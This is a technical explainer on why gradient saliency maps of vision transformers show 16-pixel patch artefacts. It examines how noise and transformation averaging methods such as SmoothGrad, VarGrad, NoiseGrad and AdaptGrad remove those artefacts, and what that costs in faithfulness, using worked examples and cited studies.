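# Averaging saliency maps over altered inputs: removing patch artefacts in vision transformers, and the cost to faithfulness

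## Saliency maps, vision transformers and the meaning of faithfulness

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an image-sized array of numbers scoring how much each pixel of a picture mattered to a model's output. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap over the picture. The model is most often an image classifier, a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine", but no explanation. A radiologist who receives the label "tumour" would like to know whether the network responded to the lesion or to a smudge on the scan, and a saliency map is one way to try to find out.

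Many classifiers are now vision transformers, which first cut the picture into square patches. Saliency maps for these networks often show patch artefacts, such as a regular grid or a texture that repeats every 16 pixels, on top of the object. One remedy is to make many slightly altered copies of the picture, compute a map for each, realign the maps and average them. The grid fades and the map looks more like the object, but it is harder to establish whether the map still matches what the network used.

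### Scores and gradients

Here x is the image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all. The function f(x) is the score that the classifier gives to one chosen class, usually the one with the highest score.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose output f is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image it behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each pixel. These derivatives, computed once on the unaltered image, are the plain gradient, and a single backward pass yields all of them. For display, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest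 of the three colour-channel derivatives at each pixel.

A related method, input times gradient, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, so it can rank pixels differently from the plain gradient. Suppose an image has a bright pixel (x₁ = 0.9) and a dark pixel (x₂ = 0.1), and the score is f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂, which gives 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. The plain gradient is (2, 5) and ranks the dark pixel higher, while input times gradient is (1.8, 0.5) and ranks the bright pixel higher. Both rankings are correct, because a small change to the dark pixel would move the score more, but the bright pixel contributes most of the current score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with two investments, and call the plain gradient a local attribution and input times gradient a global one.

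In a weighted sum without a constant, the products add up to the score. This no longer holds when a network multiplies parts of its input together, as transformers do. With f(x) = x₁x₂ and the same two pixels, the score is 0.09, but each pixel's product is also 0.09, so the map adds up to twice the score.

The multiplication has another side effect. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, describes the image in this role as a filter that does not depend on the model. A map can therefore owe some of its crisp edges to the photograph, and Ancona and colleagues thought it unclear how much. A pixel whose value is zero gets a zero in the map whatever the network does with it. (Standard preprocessing subtracts an average colour first, so zero tends to mean "average", not "black".)

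### How a vision transformer arrives at a score

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. Researchers still test saliency methods on its base version, ViT-B/16, which has 86 million parameters.

1. The network cuts a 224 by 224 image into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all, without overlap. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels in three colours, which makes 768 numbers.
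2. One linear map, learned in training and shared by all the patches, turns the 768 numbers of each patch into a vector, the token. In the base model a token also happens to have 768 entries, so the map is a 768 by 768 table of weights. The network adds a learned position vector to each token to mark where in the picture the patch came from.
3. An extra token that belongs to no patch, the class token, joins the sequence and brings it to 197.
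4. Twelve layers follow, and in each of them attention mixes the tokens. For every pair of tokens the layer computes a degree of match. It then turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one for each token, and uses these weights to blend information from all the tokens into that one. A small network then processes each token separately.
5. After the last layer, a final linear map converts the class token, and only the class token, into one score per class.

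An attention layer multiplies the tokens by mixing weights that also depend on the tokens. If X is the table of tokens, the layer computes A(X)·X·W, where A(X) contains the mixing weights and W is a fixed table of learned weights. The derivative of this product with respect to X has one part for the blending of the tokens and another for the change in the mixing weights.

Convolutional networks, the older design, slide the same small filters across the whole picture, so a shifted picture gives shifted features in every layer. Vision transformers have much less of this built in. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain, attention spans the entire image, and the network has to learn the spatial relations between patches from scratch. Standard models also do not explicitly encode symmetries such as flips and rotations, as Ông and Bökman (2026) note in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers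 Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes the contents of nearly every patch. The network may well have learned to return almost the same score, but its design does not guarantee this.

### Coarse maps or patterned maps

A saliency method for such a network can assign values to tokens or to individual pixels. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers, works at the token level. It produces 196 values, which software then interpolates to the full size of the image. Interpolation makes the map look smooth, but it can't recover separate values for a bird's eye and beak that fall in the same patch.

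Computing the derivatives all the way back to the pixels gives 50,176 positions, enough to trace a beak. But the derivatives then pass back through the linear map applied to each patch, and the regular patterns appear. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the field's standing choice between unstable pixel-level maps and coarse patch-level ones. Averaging is an attempt to keep the fine detail while removing the patterns.

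### Four ways for a map to be good

Researchers judge saliency maps by several standards but do not agree on what to call those standards. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that what one author calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity. The meanings below are common ones.

**Faithfulness** is how well a map matches what the model used. The clearest account comes from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation approximates the model and loses something, so anyone looking for counterexamples will always find one.

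**Localisation** is how much of the map's weight falls on the labelled object. One common test, the Pointing Game, checks only whether the highest pixel lands on the object, which makes it easy to pass. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran it on 1,000 photographs with a box around each object. A random point fell inside the box 61% of the time, because the objects were large and mostly central. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) report in *HiLRP* that a fixed blob that ignores the image scores at the top of the scale on data of that kind. A stricter version of the test measures the share of the map's total weight inside the object's exact outline, and a random map scores only 18% on it.

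**Stability** is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly. A map can easily be stable without locating the object well. In the 1,000-photograph benchmark, attention rollout on ViT-B/16 had a sensitivity of 0.090 (lower is steadier), against 2.692 for the plain gradient, but its highest pixel fell inside the box 64% of the time, hardly better than chance. Subhash and colleagues point out that instability comes partly from the curvature of f. If the score curves sharply near an image, an accurate gradient has to change sharply too, so an unstable map isn't necessarily wrong.

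**Equivariance** means that when the image shifts or turns, the map shifts or turns with it. If T is the change to the image x, and e(x) is the map, then equivariance requires e(Tx) = T e(x). Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, measure it by the cosine similarity between the two sides, averaged over many choices of T, with 1 as a perfect score. They require it only where the model f is invariant, meaning f(Tx) = f(x) for every image.

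That proviso matters a lot for vision transformers. Suppose that T only rearranges pixels, as a mirror flip does. If f(Tx) = f(x) for every x, differentiating both sides gives e(Tx) = T e(x) for the plain gradient, with no averaging needed. So if a plain gradient doesn't flip with the picture, the model is not exactly invariant to flips, even if it predicts the same class both times. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that a model can keep its answer after a flip or rotation but switch to different evidence, and that a faithful map should show the switch. They also warn that two maps that agree do not prove that the model relied on the same evidence both times.

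A made-up classifier shows how much these standards can differ. Its score for "horse" is just the brightness of the bottom-left corner, where one photographer's white tag appeared in the training pictures. Here are three candidate maps for a photograph with a horse in the middle.

| Map | Faithful | On the horse | Stable under noise | Equivariant under a mirror flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (marks the bottom-left corner) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
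| Outline of the horse | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed round blob in the centre | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

The only faithful map fails on localisation and equivariance, while the blob, which would be the same whatever the image showed, fails on faithfulness but does well on every other measure.

### No answer key for a photograph

Anyone can check the maps for the made-up classifier because its rule is known. Nobody knows a comparable rule for how ViT-B/16 classifies a photograph of a horse. People can draw a box around the horse, but the box marks where the horse is, not what the network used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it, and they advise against using human ratings or labels in any test of faithfulness. When a map highlights the background, the method may have failed or the network may really have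 used the background, and Ancona and colleagues observe that the two are hard to tell apart. They also suspect that people favour the map they expected to see.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. One obvious test deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and checks whether the score drops. *HiLRP*, by Nishankar and colleagues, reports that vision transformers cope so well with missing regions that the score often barely changes. A related measure correlates map values with changes in the output. In the 1,000-photograph benchmark, its average was between −0.072 and 0.085 for every method on every network. The scatter between photographs was around 0.23, so the measure could not rank the methods.

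Artificial pictures with a known answer avoid the problem, but they cover a narrower range of cases than photographs do. Proofs don't depend on pictures, but they hold only under their assumptions. A case for or against averaging has to draw on all of these kinds of evidence.

### Error, or part of the answer?

Averaging dates back to the first gradient maps, which Simonyan and colleagues computed on ten cropped and mirrored pieces of each picture and then averaged. Current methods average over copies with random noise, as SmoothGrad does, or over shifted, flipped or rotated copies. DAVE, a 2026 method for vision transformers, does both and also modifies the gradient.

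The averaged maps look better, and they score better on localisation and stability. On ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's highest pixel landed in the object's box 85% of the time, against 65% for the plain gradient. SmoothGrad's maps were also more stable, with a sensitivity of 0.699 against 2.692. The faithfulness correlation was close to zero for both methods.

The grid in a plain gradient map is part of the derivative, not an error in it, so averaging it away may remove part of the explanation. Wróbel and colleagues concede that the grid-like components "contribute to the model's overall behavior", but they suppress them, arguing that a pattern that hardly varies from image to image does little to explain any one prediction. That is a fair argument for someone who wants to know why this photograph and not another was classified as "horse".

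Averaging is harder to justify for the classifier with the white tag. Its plain gradient is also the same for every image. If we average over the photograph and its mirror image, the map from the mirrored copy lies on the bottom-right corner once it is flipped back, so half the weight is on pixels that have no effect on the score.

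## Where patch and checkerboard patterns come from

In a vision transformer, a pixel can affect the class score only through the token of its own patch, and all patches share the same table of weights. These two properties explain most of the grid pattern in saliency maps.

### The same templates in every patch

Let xₚ be the 768 pixel values of patch p, and let E be the shared table of weights. The token is

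zₚ = E·xₚ + cₚ

where cₚ is the position vector for that place in the image. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023) describes the same step as a convolution whose 16 by 16 filters move 16 pixels at a time.

Now let gₚ be the token gradient, the list of derivatives of the score f with respect to each entry of the token. The chain rule gives

∂f/∂xₚ = Eᵀ·gₚ

where Eᵀ is E with its rows and columns swapped. The formula is exact. Each row of E has 768 numbers, one for each pixel value, so it can be folded back into a small colour picture of 16 by 16 pixels. Multiplying by Eᵀ takes each of these pictures, scales it by the matching entry of gₚ and adds them all up. The rows therefore work as templates, and every patch of every plain gradient map is a mixture of the same templates. Only the amounts change from patch to patch. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues extracted the main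 components of the learned templates, they found what look like building blocks for the fine structure inside a patch.

To see why this produces a regular pattern, let ḡ be the average of the token gradients over all the patches, and let dₚ be what is left over in patch p, so that gₚ = ḡ + dₚ. Then

∂f/∂xₚ = Eᵀ·ḡ + Eᵀ·dₚ

The term Eᵀ·ḡ is identical in every patch. Unless it is flat, it adds a texture to the map that repeats every 16 pixels, over both the dog and the lawn. The other term differs between patches and isn't constrained to change smoothly from one to the next, so it tends to jump at the borders.

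A one-dimensional example shows both effects. Take 12 pixels in three patches of four, with tokens that have only two entries. The rows of E are (1, 3, 3, 1), which gives more weight to the middle of a patch, and (1, 1, −1, −1), which compares its left half with its right half. Suppose the rest of the network produces these token gradients:

| | Pixels 1–4 | Pixels 5–8 | Pixels 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
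| Token gradient | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Resulting map | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 3, 7, 5, 1 | 1, 5, 7, 3 |

In the middle patch, for instance, 2 × (1, 3, 3, 1) + 1 × (1, 1, −1, −1) = (3, 7, 5, 1). The three token gradients differ, but every patch has a bump in the middle. The average token gradient is (5/3, 0), so the repeated part of the map is 5/3 × (1, 3, 3, 1), or roughly (1.7, 5, 5, 1.7). The map also steps from 1 to 3 between pixels 4 and 5.

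Steps can appear even when the template is uniform. If E had the single row (1, 1, 1, 1) and the token gradients were 1, 3 and 2, the map would be four 1s, then four 3s, then four 2s.

A weaker repeating pattern remains even if the token gradients average out to zero. The derivative at one pixel position is the product of gₚ with that position's column of E. A position whose column contains large weights therefore tends to get large derivatives, positive or negative, in every patch. Most maps drop the signs for display, so the grid is still visible.

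Trained networks do seem to be uneven in this way. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), a paper about attacks on vision transformers, maps how sensitive a network is to changes at each position, regardless of what the picture shows. The sensitivity follows the patches, which the paper attributes to the network using the same weights for each one. Photographs may be part of the reason. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that eight of 768 directions account for 90% of the variance among 16 by 16 patches from ImageNet, the photograph collection on which most of these classifiers are trained. A network trained on such patches gains little from treating all 768 directions equally. This is an inference, though, because the paper is about image generators and not the weights of classifiers.

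Wróbel and colleagues attribute the grid to the patch embedding and to how attention routes information. The embedding supplies Eᵀ in the formula. Attention affects gₚ, because it gives some patches much more influence on the class token than their neighbours have.

### What 20 noisy copies leave behind

Adding noise to an image does not move the patch borders. Each noisy copy has a gradient of the form Eᵀ·gₚ with the same E, so the average over the copies is Eᵀ times the average token gradient. The averaged map may be less noisy, but it is still a mixture of the same templates.

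In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) compared ViT-B/16 with two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using the same training and preprocessing. They averaged each map over 20 noisy copies of the input. The transformer's maps consistently kept a visible patchwork, which Bacha and George attribute to the patch embedding.

This evidence is modest because Bacha and George judged the patchwork by eye, and their maps show which pixels of a training picture most affect a measure of its similarity to a test picture, rather than explaining a class score. However, Wróbel and colleagues show patch grids in maps of ordinary class scores for both SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

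The architecture allows a map made of flat squares, as the staircase shows, but does not require one. E in the base model has 768 templates for 768 pixel values, which is enough, in principle, for any pattern inside a patch. So Bacha and George also go a little too far when they write that the patch size limits the resolution of the map and that values often look uniform within a patch.

### Three patterns with other causes

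Several other regularities in heatmaps look like patch artefacts, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Pattern | Appearance on a 224-pixel image | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch artefact | Texture repeating every 16 pixels, steps at patch borders | Pixel gradients of vision transformers |
| Checkerboard | Fine alternation, often every 2 pixels | Gradients of convolutional networks |
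| Coarse blocks | Squares 32 pixels wide | Grad-CAM maps from networks that end in a 7 by 7 grid |
| High-norm tokens | A few isolated patches, mostly in plain background | Feature and attention maps of transformers |

Checkerboard patterns are the artefacts most closely related to patch patterns. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) studied image generators that enlarge a small array by having each of its points add values to a square in a larger one. If the width of the squares is not divisible by the distance between their starting points, they overlap unevenly. With squares three pixels wide, starting every two pixels, some positions along a line are covered by two squares and others by one. In two dimensions, some positions are covered by four squares and others by one. Computing the gradient of a convolutional layer is the same operation, so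 a classifier whose filters move two pixels at a time (a stride of two) can have a checkerboard in its gradient.

Patches that are 16 pixels wide and start 16 pixels apart do not overlap, so uneven overlap cannot be the cause of the transformer grid. However, Odena and colleagues found that generators with even overlap often learned filters that caused similar patterns. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves two pixels at a time over an image of ones. The gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels of every 2 by 2 block and −1 at the fourth. This filter is equivalent to a patch embedding with 2 by 2 pixel patches and a single template.

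Some layers skip positions altogether. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain filters one pixel wide with a stride of two, and *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through such a layer.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, is another source. During backpropagation, the gradient goes only to the position that held the largest value. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the amount of fine detail in the gradients of a ResNet-50 and found that it jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the pattern doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. The gradients contained clearly less fine detail when the network used average pooling instead.

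A light blur can remove the checkerboard but leave the patch grid visible, because the two patterns differ in scale. A checkerboard that repeats every two pixels has 112 cycles across a 224-pixel image. The patch grid has only 14, plus finer components at multiples of 14.

**Coarse blocks** come from enlargement. Grad-CAM, a popular method, uses the feature maps near the end of a network, which are small arrays showing where the network responded to particular features. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps up and stretches the result to the size of the picture. In the benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues, three of the transformers (Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S) end in a 7 by 7 grid, so Grad-CAM stretches 49 values by a factor of 32. The edges of the visible squares match those of the grid cells.

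Swin-B computes attention inside windows and shifts the windows between layers. Nishankar and colleagues rule out this shifting as the cause of the blocks because PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S have no shifted windows but show the same blocks, or stronger ones. Grad-CAM++, a variant of the method, also produces the blocks because it uses the same 7 by 7 grid. Full-resolution gradient maps don't have them, but on Swin-B these maps show a finer texture that seems to line up with the attention windows, though Nishankar and colleagues did not measure it.

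**High-norm tokens** arise inside the network. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that around 2% of patch tokens leave the network with a norm (overall length) about ten times that of the others. These high-norm tokens appear mainly in uniform background, in patches that closely resemble their neighbours. In DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels, they appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training.

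Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what the high-norm ones contain. The models correctly predicted a token's position in the image 42% of the time from a normal token and 23% from a high-norm one. When naming the type of aircraft in a photograph, they were right 17% of the time from a normal token and 79% from a high-norm one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They then added a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and can store this information instead. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and classification accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but the network has to be trained with the registers in place. *SINDER* (2024) attributes the problem to the weights instead, and reports that limiting how far the linear layers of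 DINOv2 can stretch a token reduced both the norms and the number of defective tokens.

A high-norm token would disturb a pixel gradient only if its token gradient were also large. In that case, a patch of empty sky could show high saliency. The pixel gradient still passes through Eᵀ when registers are added, so there is no reason to expect registers to remove the 16-pixel texture.

Transformer features can also contain a grid. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, traced it to the position vectors. Feeding DINOv2 an image of zeros produced much the same pattern as a real picture. In video, the pattern stayed in place while the scene changed, and a DINOv2 network trained without position vectors did not have it. Yang and colleagues also found the pattern in smaller networks without extreme norms, and faintly in networks with registers. *Suppressing Non-Semantic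 Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) reported that in networks trained to fill in hidden parts of images, some of the main directions in which tokens vary depend strongly on the patch's position.

These patterns are in features, not in saliency maps, and the formula for the token limits how they can affect a saliency map. The position vector cₚ is a constant, so it drops out when zₚ is differentiated with respect to xₚ. It cannot change the templates, but it can change gₚ, since every later layer receives it, and so it may add steps between patches.

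### The grid is partly true

In the 12-pixel example, changing a pixel in the middle of the first patch moves the score three times as much as changing one at its edge, so a method that flattens the bump removes accurate information about the network.

Patches also affect what the network can do, because it always processes the 256 pixel positions of a patch jointly, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) stresses. For example, *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by having them count the cells in a grid of coloured squares. When the edges between squares disappear at the level of the patches, the models can no longer count reliably. As the squares grow, accuracy falls and recovers periodically.

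Classifiers can be sensitive to the grid too. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022), the small transformer DeiT-S was more vulnerable to an adversarial square of pixels that filled exactly one patch than to one of the same size that straddled four. An adversarially trained version did not show this difference, so the strength of the effect depends on training as well as design.

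Herdt and colleagues tested ways to remove the checkerboard pattern from the saliency maps of convolutional networks. One method changes only the backward pass. At each strided layer, it shifts the gradient by zero or one pixel along each axis and averages the four versions. On a deletion test, the smoothed maps did 16.2% worse than the originals, on average over the ImageNet networks. They did 0.84% better on the reverse test, which adds pixels to a blurred image. Another method, which replaced the strided layers with smoother substitutes, did 11.8% worse on deletion. Herdt and colleagues think the deletion results probably got worse because some pixels do affect the original network more than others.

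Muzellec and colleagues found contrary evidence. After they removed the finest detail from the gradient, it still predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as before, in both a vision transformer and convolutional networks. This result is less conclusive for the patch grid, because a filter can remove a lot of fine detail and still keep a pattern with only 14 cycles.

Odena and colleagues take a view between the two. They accept that in a checkerboard some positions have many times the influence of their neighbours, but call the difference "basically arbitrary" because it comes from the spacing of the filters and not from anything in the picture.

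Whether the grid belongs in an explanation depends on which changes to the image the reader cares about. The first patch of the example has the map (1, 3, 3, 1), which flattens to (2, 2, 2, 2). If all four pixels become brighter by 0.1, both maps correctly predict that the score rises by 0.8. If only the second pixel does, the score rises by 0.3, but the flattened map predicts 0.2. A radiologist asking about a lesion that covers hundreds of pixels might never notice this error, but an engineer checking whether a single faulty camera pixel could change the result would get the wrong answer.

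## How noise averaging and transformation averaging are done

Noise averaging and transformation averaging compute a separate map for each of many altered copies of the image, then average the maps pixel by pixel. The flattened map (2, 2, 2, 2), by contrast, is an average over neighbouring pixels. Noise doesn't move the object, so the maps already line up. A shift, flip or rotation does, so the change has to be reversed on each map before averaging.

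### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, investigated why plain gradient maps look grainy. They took a photograph and a copy with very faint noise, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along the straight line between the two. Every image on the line looked the same to a person, and the network classified them all correctly, but the derivatives changed a great deal. Many networks contain units that output zero for any negative input, so the score has kinks where its slope can jump. Smilkov and colleagues concluded that the gradient at a single point means less than its average over the neighbourhood. They did not rule out that the grain faithfully describes the network.

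Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. Add a separate random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Compute the plain gradient of the class score for this noisy copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n maps, and average them pixel by pixel.

If M(x) is the plain gradient map of image x, the result is

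M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + εₖ)

where εₖ is the noise in copy k. *SmoothGrad* recommends a σ of 10% to 20% of the distance between the lowest and highest pixel values. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, that is about 26 to 51 levels of brightness, enough to make a photograph visibly grainy. Beyond 50 copies the maps hardly changed. Smilkov and colleagues chose these settings by eye on Inception v3, a convolutional network, and noted that the best noise level varied from image to image. The method helped most when the object stood in front of a plain background, and they left the reason open.

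For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues preferred to display the absolute values of the derivatives, because a ball gives negative derivatives when it is darker than its background and positive ones when it is lighter. They also capped the values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map look black. If signed derivatives are averaged, positive and negative values at a pixel can cancel. The result is an estimate of the gradient of the averaged classifier, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Squaring the derivatives before averaging prevents the cancellation.

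### Averaging squares, or taking the variance

Suppose the derivatives in four noisy copies are 3, 3, 3 and 3 at pixel A, and 5, −5, 5 and −5 at pixel B. Three common ways of combining these values do not all rank the same pixel as more important.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (average) | 3 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (average of the squares) | 9 | 25 |
| VarGrad (variance) | 0 | 25 |

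In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues describe SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant, although it was the default in the public SmoothGrad code. VarGrad appears in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) writes VarGrad as a variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average. SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore the sum of VarGrad and the squared SmoothGrad map. In the table, these sums are 9 = 0 + 9 and 25 = 25 + 0.

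VarGrad measures how much the gradient changes near the image, not how large it is. For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so VarGrad is zero at every pixel, however large the weights. If the score is a quadratic function of the pixels, VarGrad at a pixel equals σ² times the sum of the squared second derivatives involving that pixel, which does not depend on the gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cites a more general proof that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives. Replacing f by −f reverses every gradient but leaves every variance unchanged, so VarGrad cannot be an estimator of a smoothed model's gradient, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* counts it as one.

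Squaring the derivatives before averaging them does not help remove the patch grid, because squares cannot cancel. Averaging the signed derivatives lets some of the large ones cancel at pixel positions with large weights in the embedding table E.

Software adds to the confusion over names, because libraries have different defaults and two maps reported as "SmoothGrad" may have been computed differently. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, squares the gradients by default and uses 25 noisy copies. It sets σ to 15% of the range between the image's lowest and highest values, so a low-contrast scan gets less noise than a high-contrast one. Captum, a library for PyTorch, offers all three ways of combining the maps, but defaults to the ordinary average over 5 copies.

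### Noise on the weights

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) questioned whether SmoothGrad works by smoothing alone. They found that noise at the recommended level of 10% to 20% is strong enough to push images across the decision boundary and significantly reduces the network's accuracy. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly by picking up gradients near the boundary, where the score is steepest.

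NoiseGrad leaves the image unchanged and multiplies each of the network's weights by a random factor with mean 1. It computes a saliency map with the altered network, then averages the maps from many such networks. Bykov and colleagues set the noise level by increasing it until the network has lost about 5% of its accuracy advantage over random guessing, so a classifier with 1,000 classes and 80% accuracy would drop to about 76%. FusionGrad applies noise to both the image and the weights, at half the usual level for each. Bykov and colleagues found that 10 samples were enough in their experiments.

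Bykov and colleagues worked with convolutional networks, so their results leave the patch grid open. NoiseGrad does alter the templates in E, which noise on the image never does. But the random factors average to 1, so the altered templates average back to the originals, and much of the grid should survive. (This is only a rough argument, because the changes in the weights also affect the token gradients.)

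### Noise that stays within the pixel range

Adding noise to a nearly white pixel often pushes its value above the valid maximum. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often noise puts pixel values out of range by applying SmoothGrad with 20% noise and 50 copies to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every photograph was affected. The network was not trained on such values, so its gradients there may have little relevance to real pictures.

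Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level. If dᵢ is the distance from pixel value xᵢ to the nearer end of the valid range, then

σᵢ = dᵢ / (√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2))

where erfinv is the inverse of the error function and c is a confidence level. At the recommended c = 0.95, the divisor is about 2.24. After standard preprocessing, ImageNet pixel values run from −2.12 to 2.64, and the two methods treat a mid-grey, a bright and a white pixel as follows.

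| Pixel value | SmoothGrad noise (σ) | Outside the range | AdaptGrad noise (σ) | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (middle) | 0.95 | 1.2% | 1.06 | 2.5% |
| 2.00 (bright) | 0.95 | 25% | 0.29 | 1.3% |
| 2.64 (maximum) | 0.95 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

At c = 0.95, the formula lets at most 2.5% of a pixel's noisy values leave the range, rather than the 5% its name suggests. It gives mid-grey pixels slightly more noise than SmoothGrad does and pure white pixels none. An overexposed sky is therefore the same in every copy, but its gradients still vary because the rest of the picture changes.

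Zhou and colleagues blame the out-of-range values for the grain that remains in SmoothGrad maps even with many copies. The 12.62% figure does not establish this, because they define "inherent noise" as the share of values outside the range, which is a property of the noisy images and not of the maps. They ran the image experiments on convolutional networks, and there is no reason to expect AdaptGrad to remove a vision transformer's grid, because every copy still passes through the same E.

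### A vote on each pixel

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the average with a vote. Their method works with any saliency map and provides a mathematical guarantee for individual pixels:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, with σ = 0.15, and compute a map for each.
2. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as important (1) and the rest as unimportant (0).
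3. For each pixel, test whether one of these labels has a probability above 75% under the noise, allowing for the luck of a sample of only 100.
4. If so, certify the pixel with that label. Otherwise, abstain.

With 99.9% confidence, a certified label stays the same under any change to the image whose length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is below R. R equals σ times the 75th percentile of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.15, R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10.

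This is a small radius. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 image, each can move by only about 0.00026. The guarantee also covers only the result of the vote, so the map of the unaltered image can still change completely. A certified pixel may also have had no influence on the score.

An artefact that stays in the same place can easily pass the vote. When Anani and colleagues computed plain gradients at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18, the maps were almost constant, grid-like patterns. The method certified a large share of their pixels, but the certified pixels located the right object no better than chance. Removing them still made the network's confidence drop steeply, which Anani and colleagues attribute to the damage that deleting a grid does to a picture. At the input pixels, the plain gradient had almost no certified pixels, while RISE, which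 hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, had the highest share.

### Moving the maps back

Transformation averaging needs an extra step. Let T₁ to Tₙ be random shifts, flips or rotations, and let e(x) be the map of image x. Each round transforms the image, computes the map and then applies the reverse transformation to the map:

ē(x) = (1/n) · Σ Tₖ⁻¹ e(Tₖx)

An example is a row of eight pixels divided into patches of two. The saliency map gives 6 to an object at pixel 4, and the patch grid adds 2 to the first pixel of every patch. Shifting the image one pixel to the right, with the last pixel wrapping around to the first position, moves the object to pixel 5 but leaves the grid where it is.

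| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the original | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Map of the shifted image | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The same map, moved back | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average with the undo step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average without it | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Moving the map back puts the object at pixel 4 again and shifts the grid by one pixel, so the high values of one grid line up with the low values of the other and average out. Without this step, the grid stays at full strength and the object is spread over two pixels. Averaging over all eight possible shifts without moving the maps back gives values that alternate between 2.75 and 0.75, wherever the object is. Even when the map is moved back, a shift of two pixels, the full width of a patch, would leave the grid unchanged.

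Saliency maps need the undo step because they must move with the picture, but some other kinds of explanation do not need it. Crabbé and van der Schaar also study lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. Such a list should stay the same when the picture moves, so averaging over moved copies without undoing the moves makes it more consistent.

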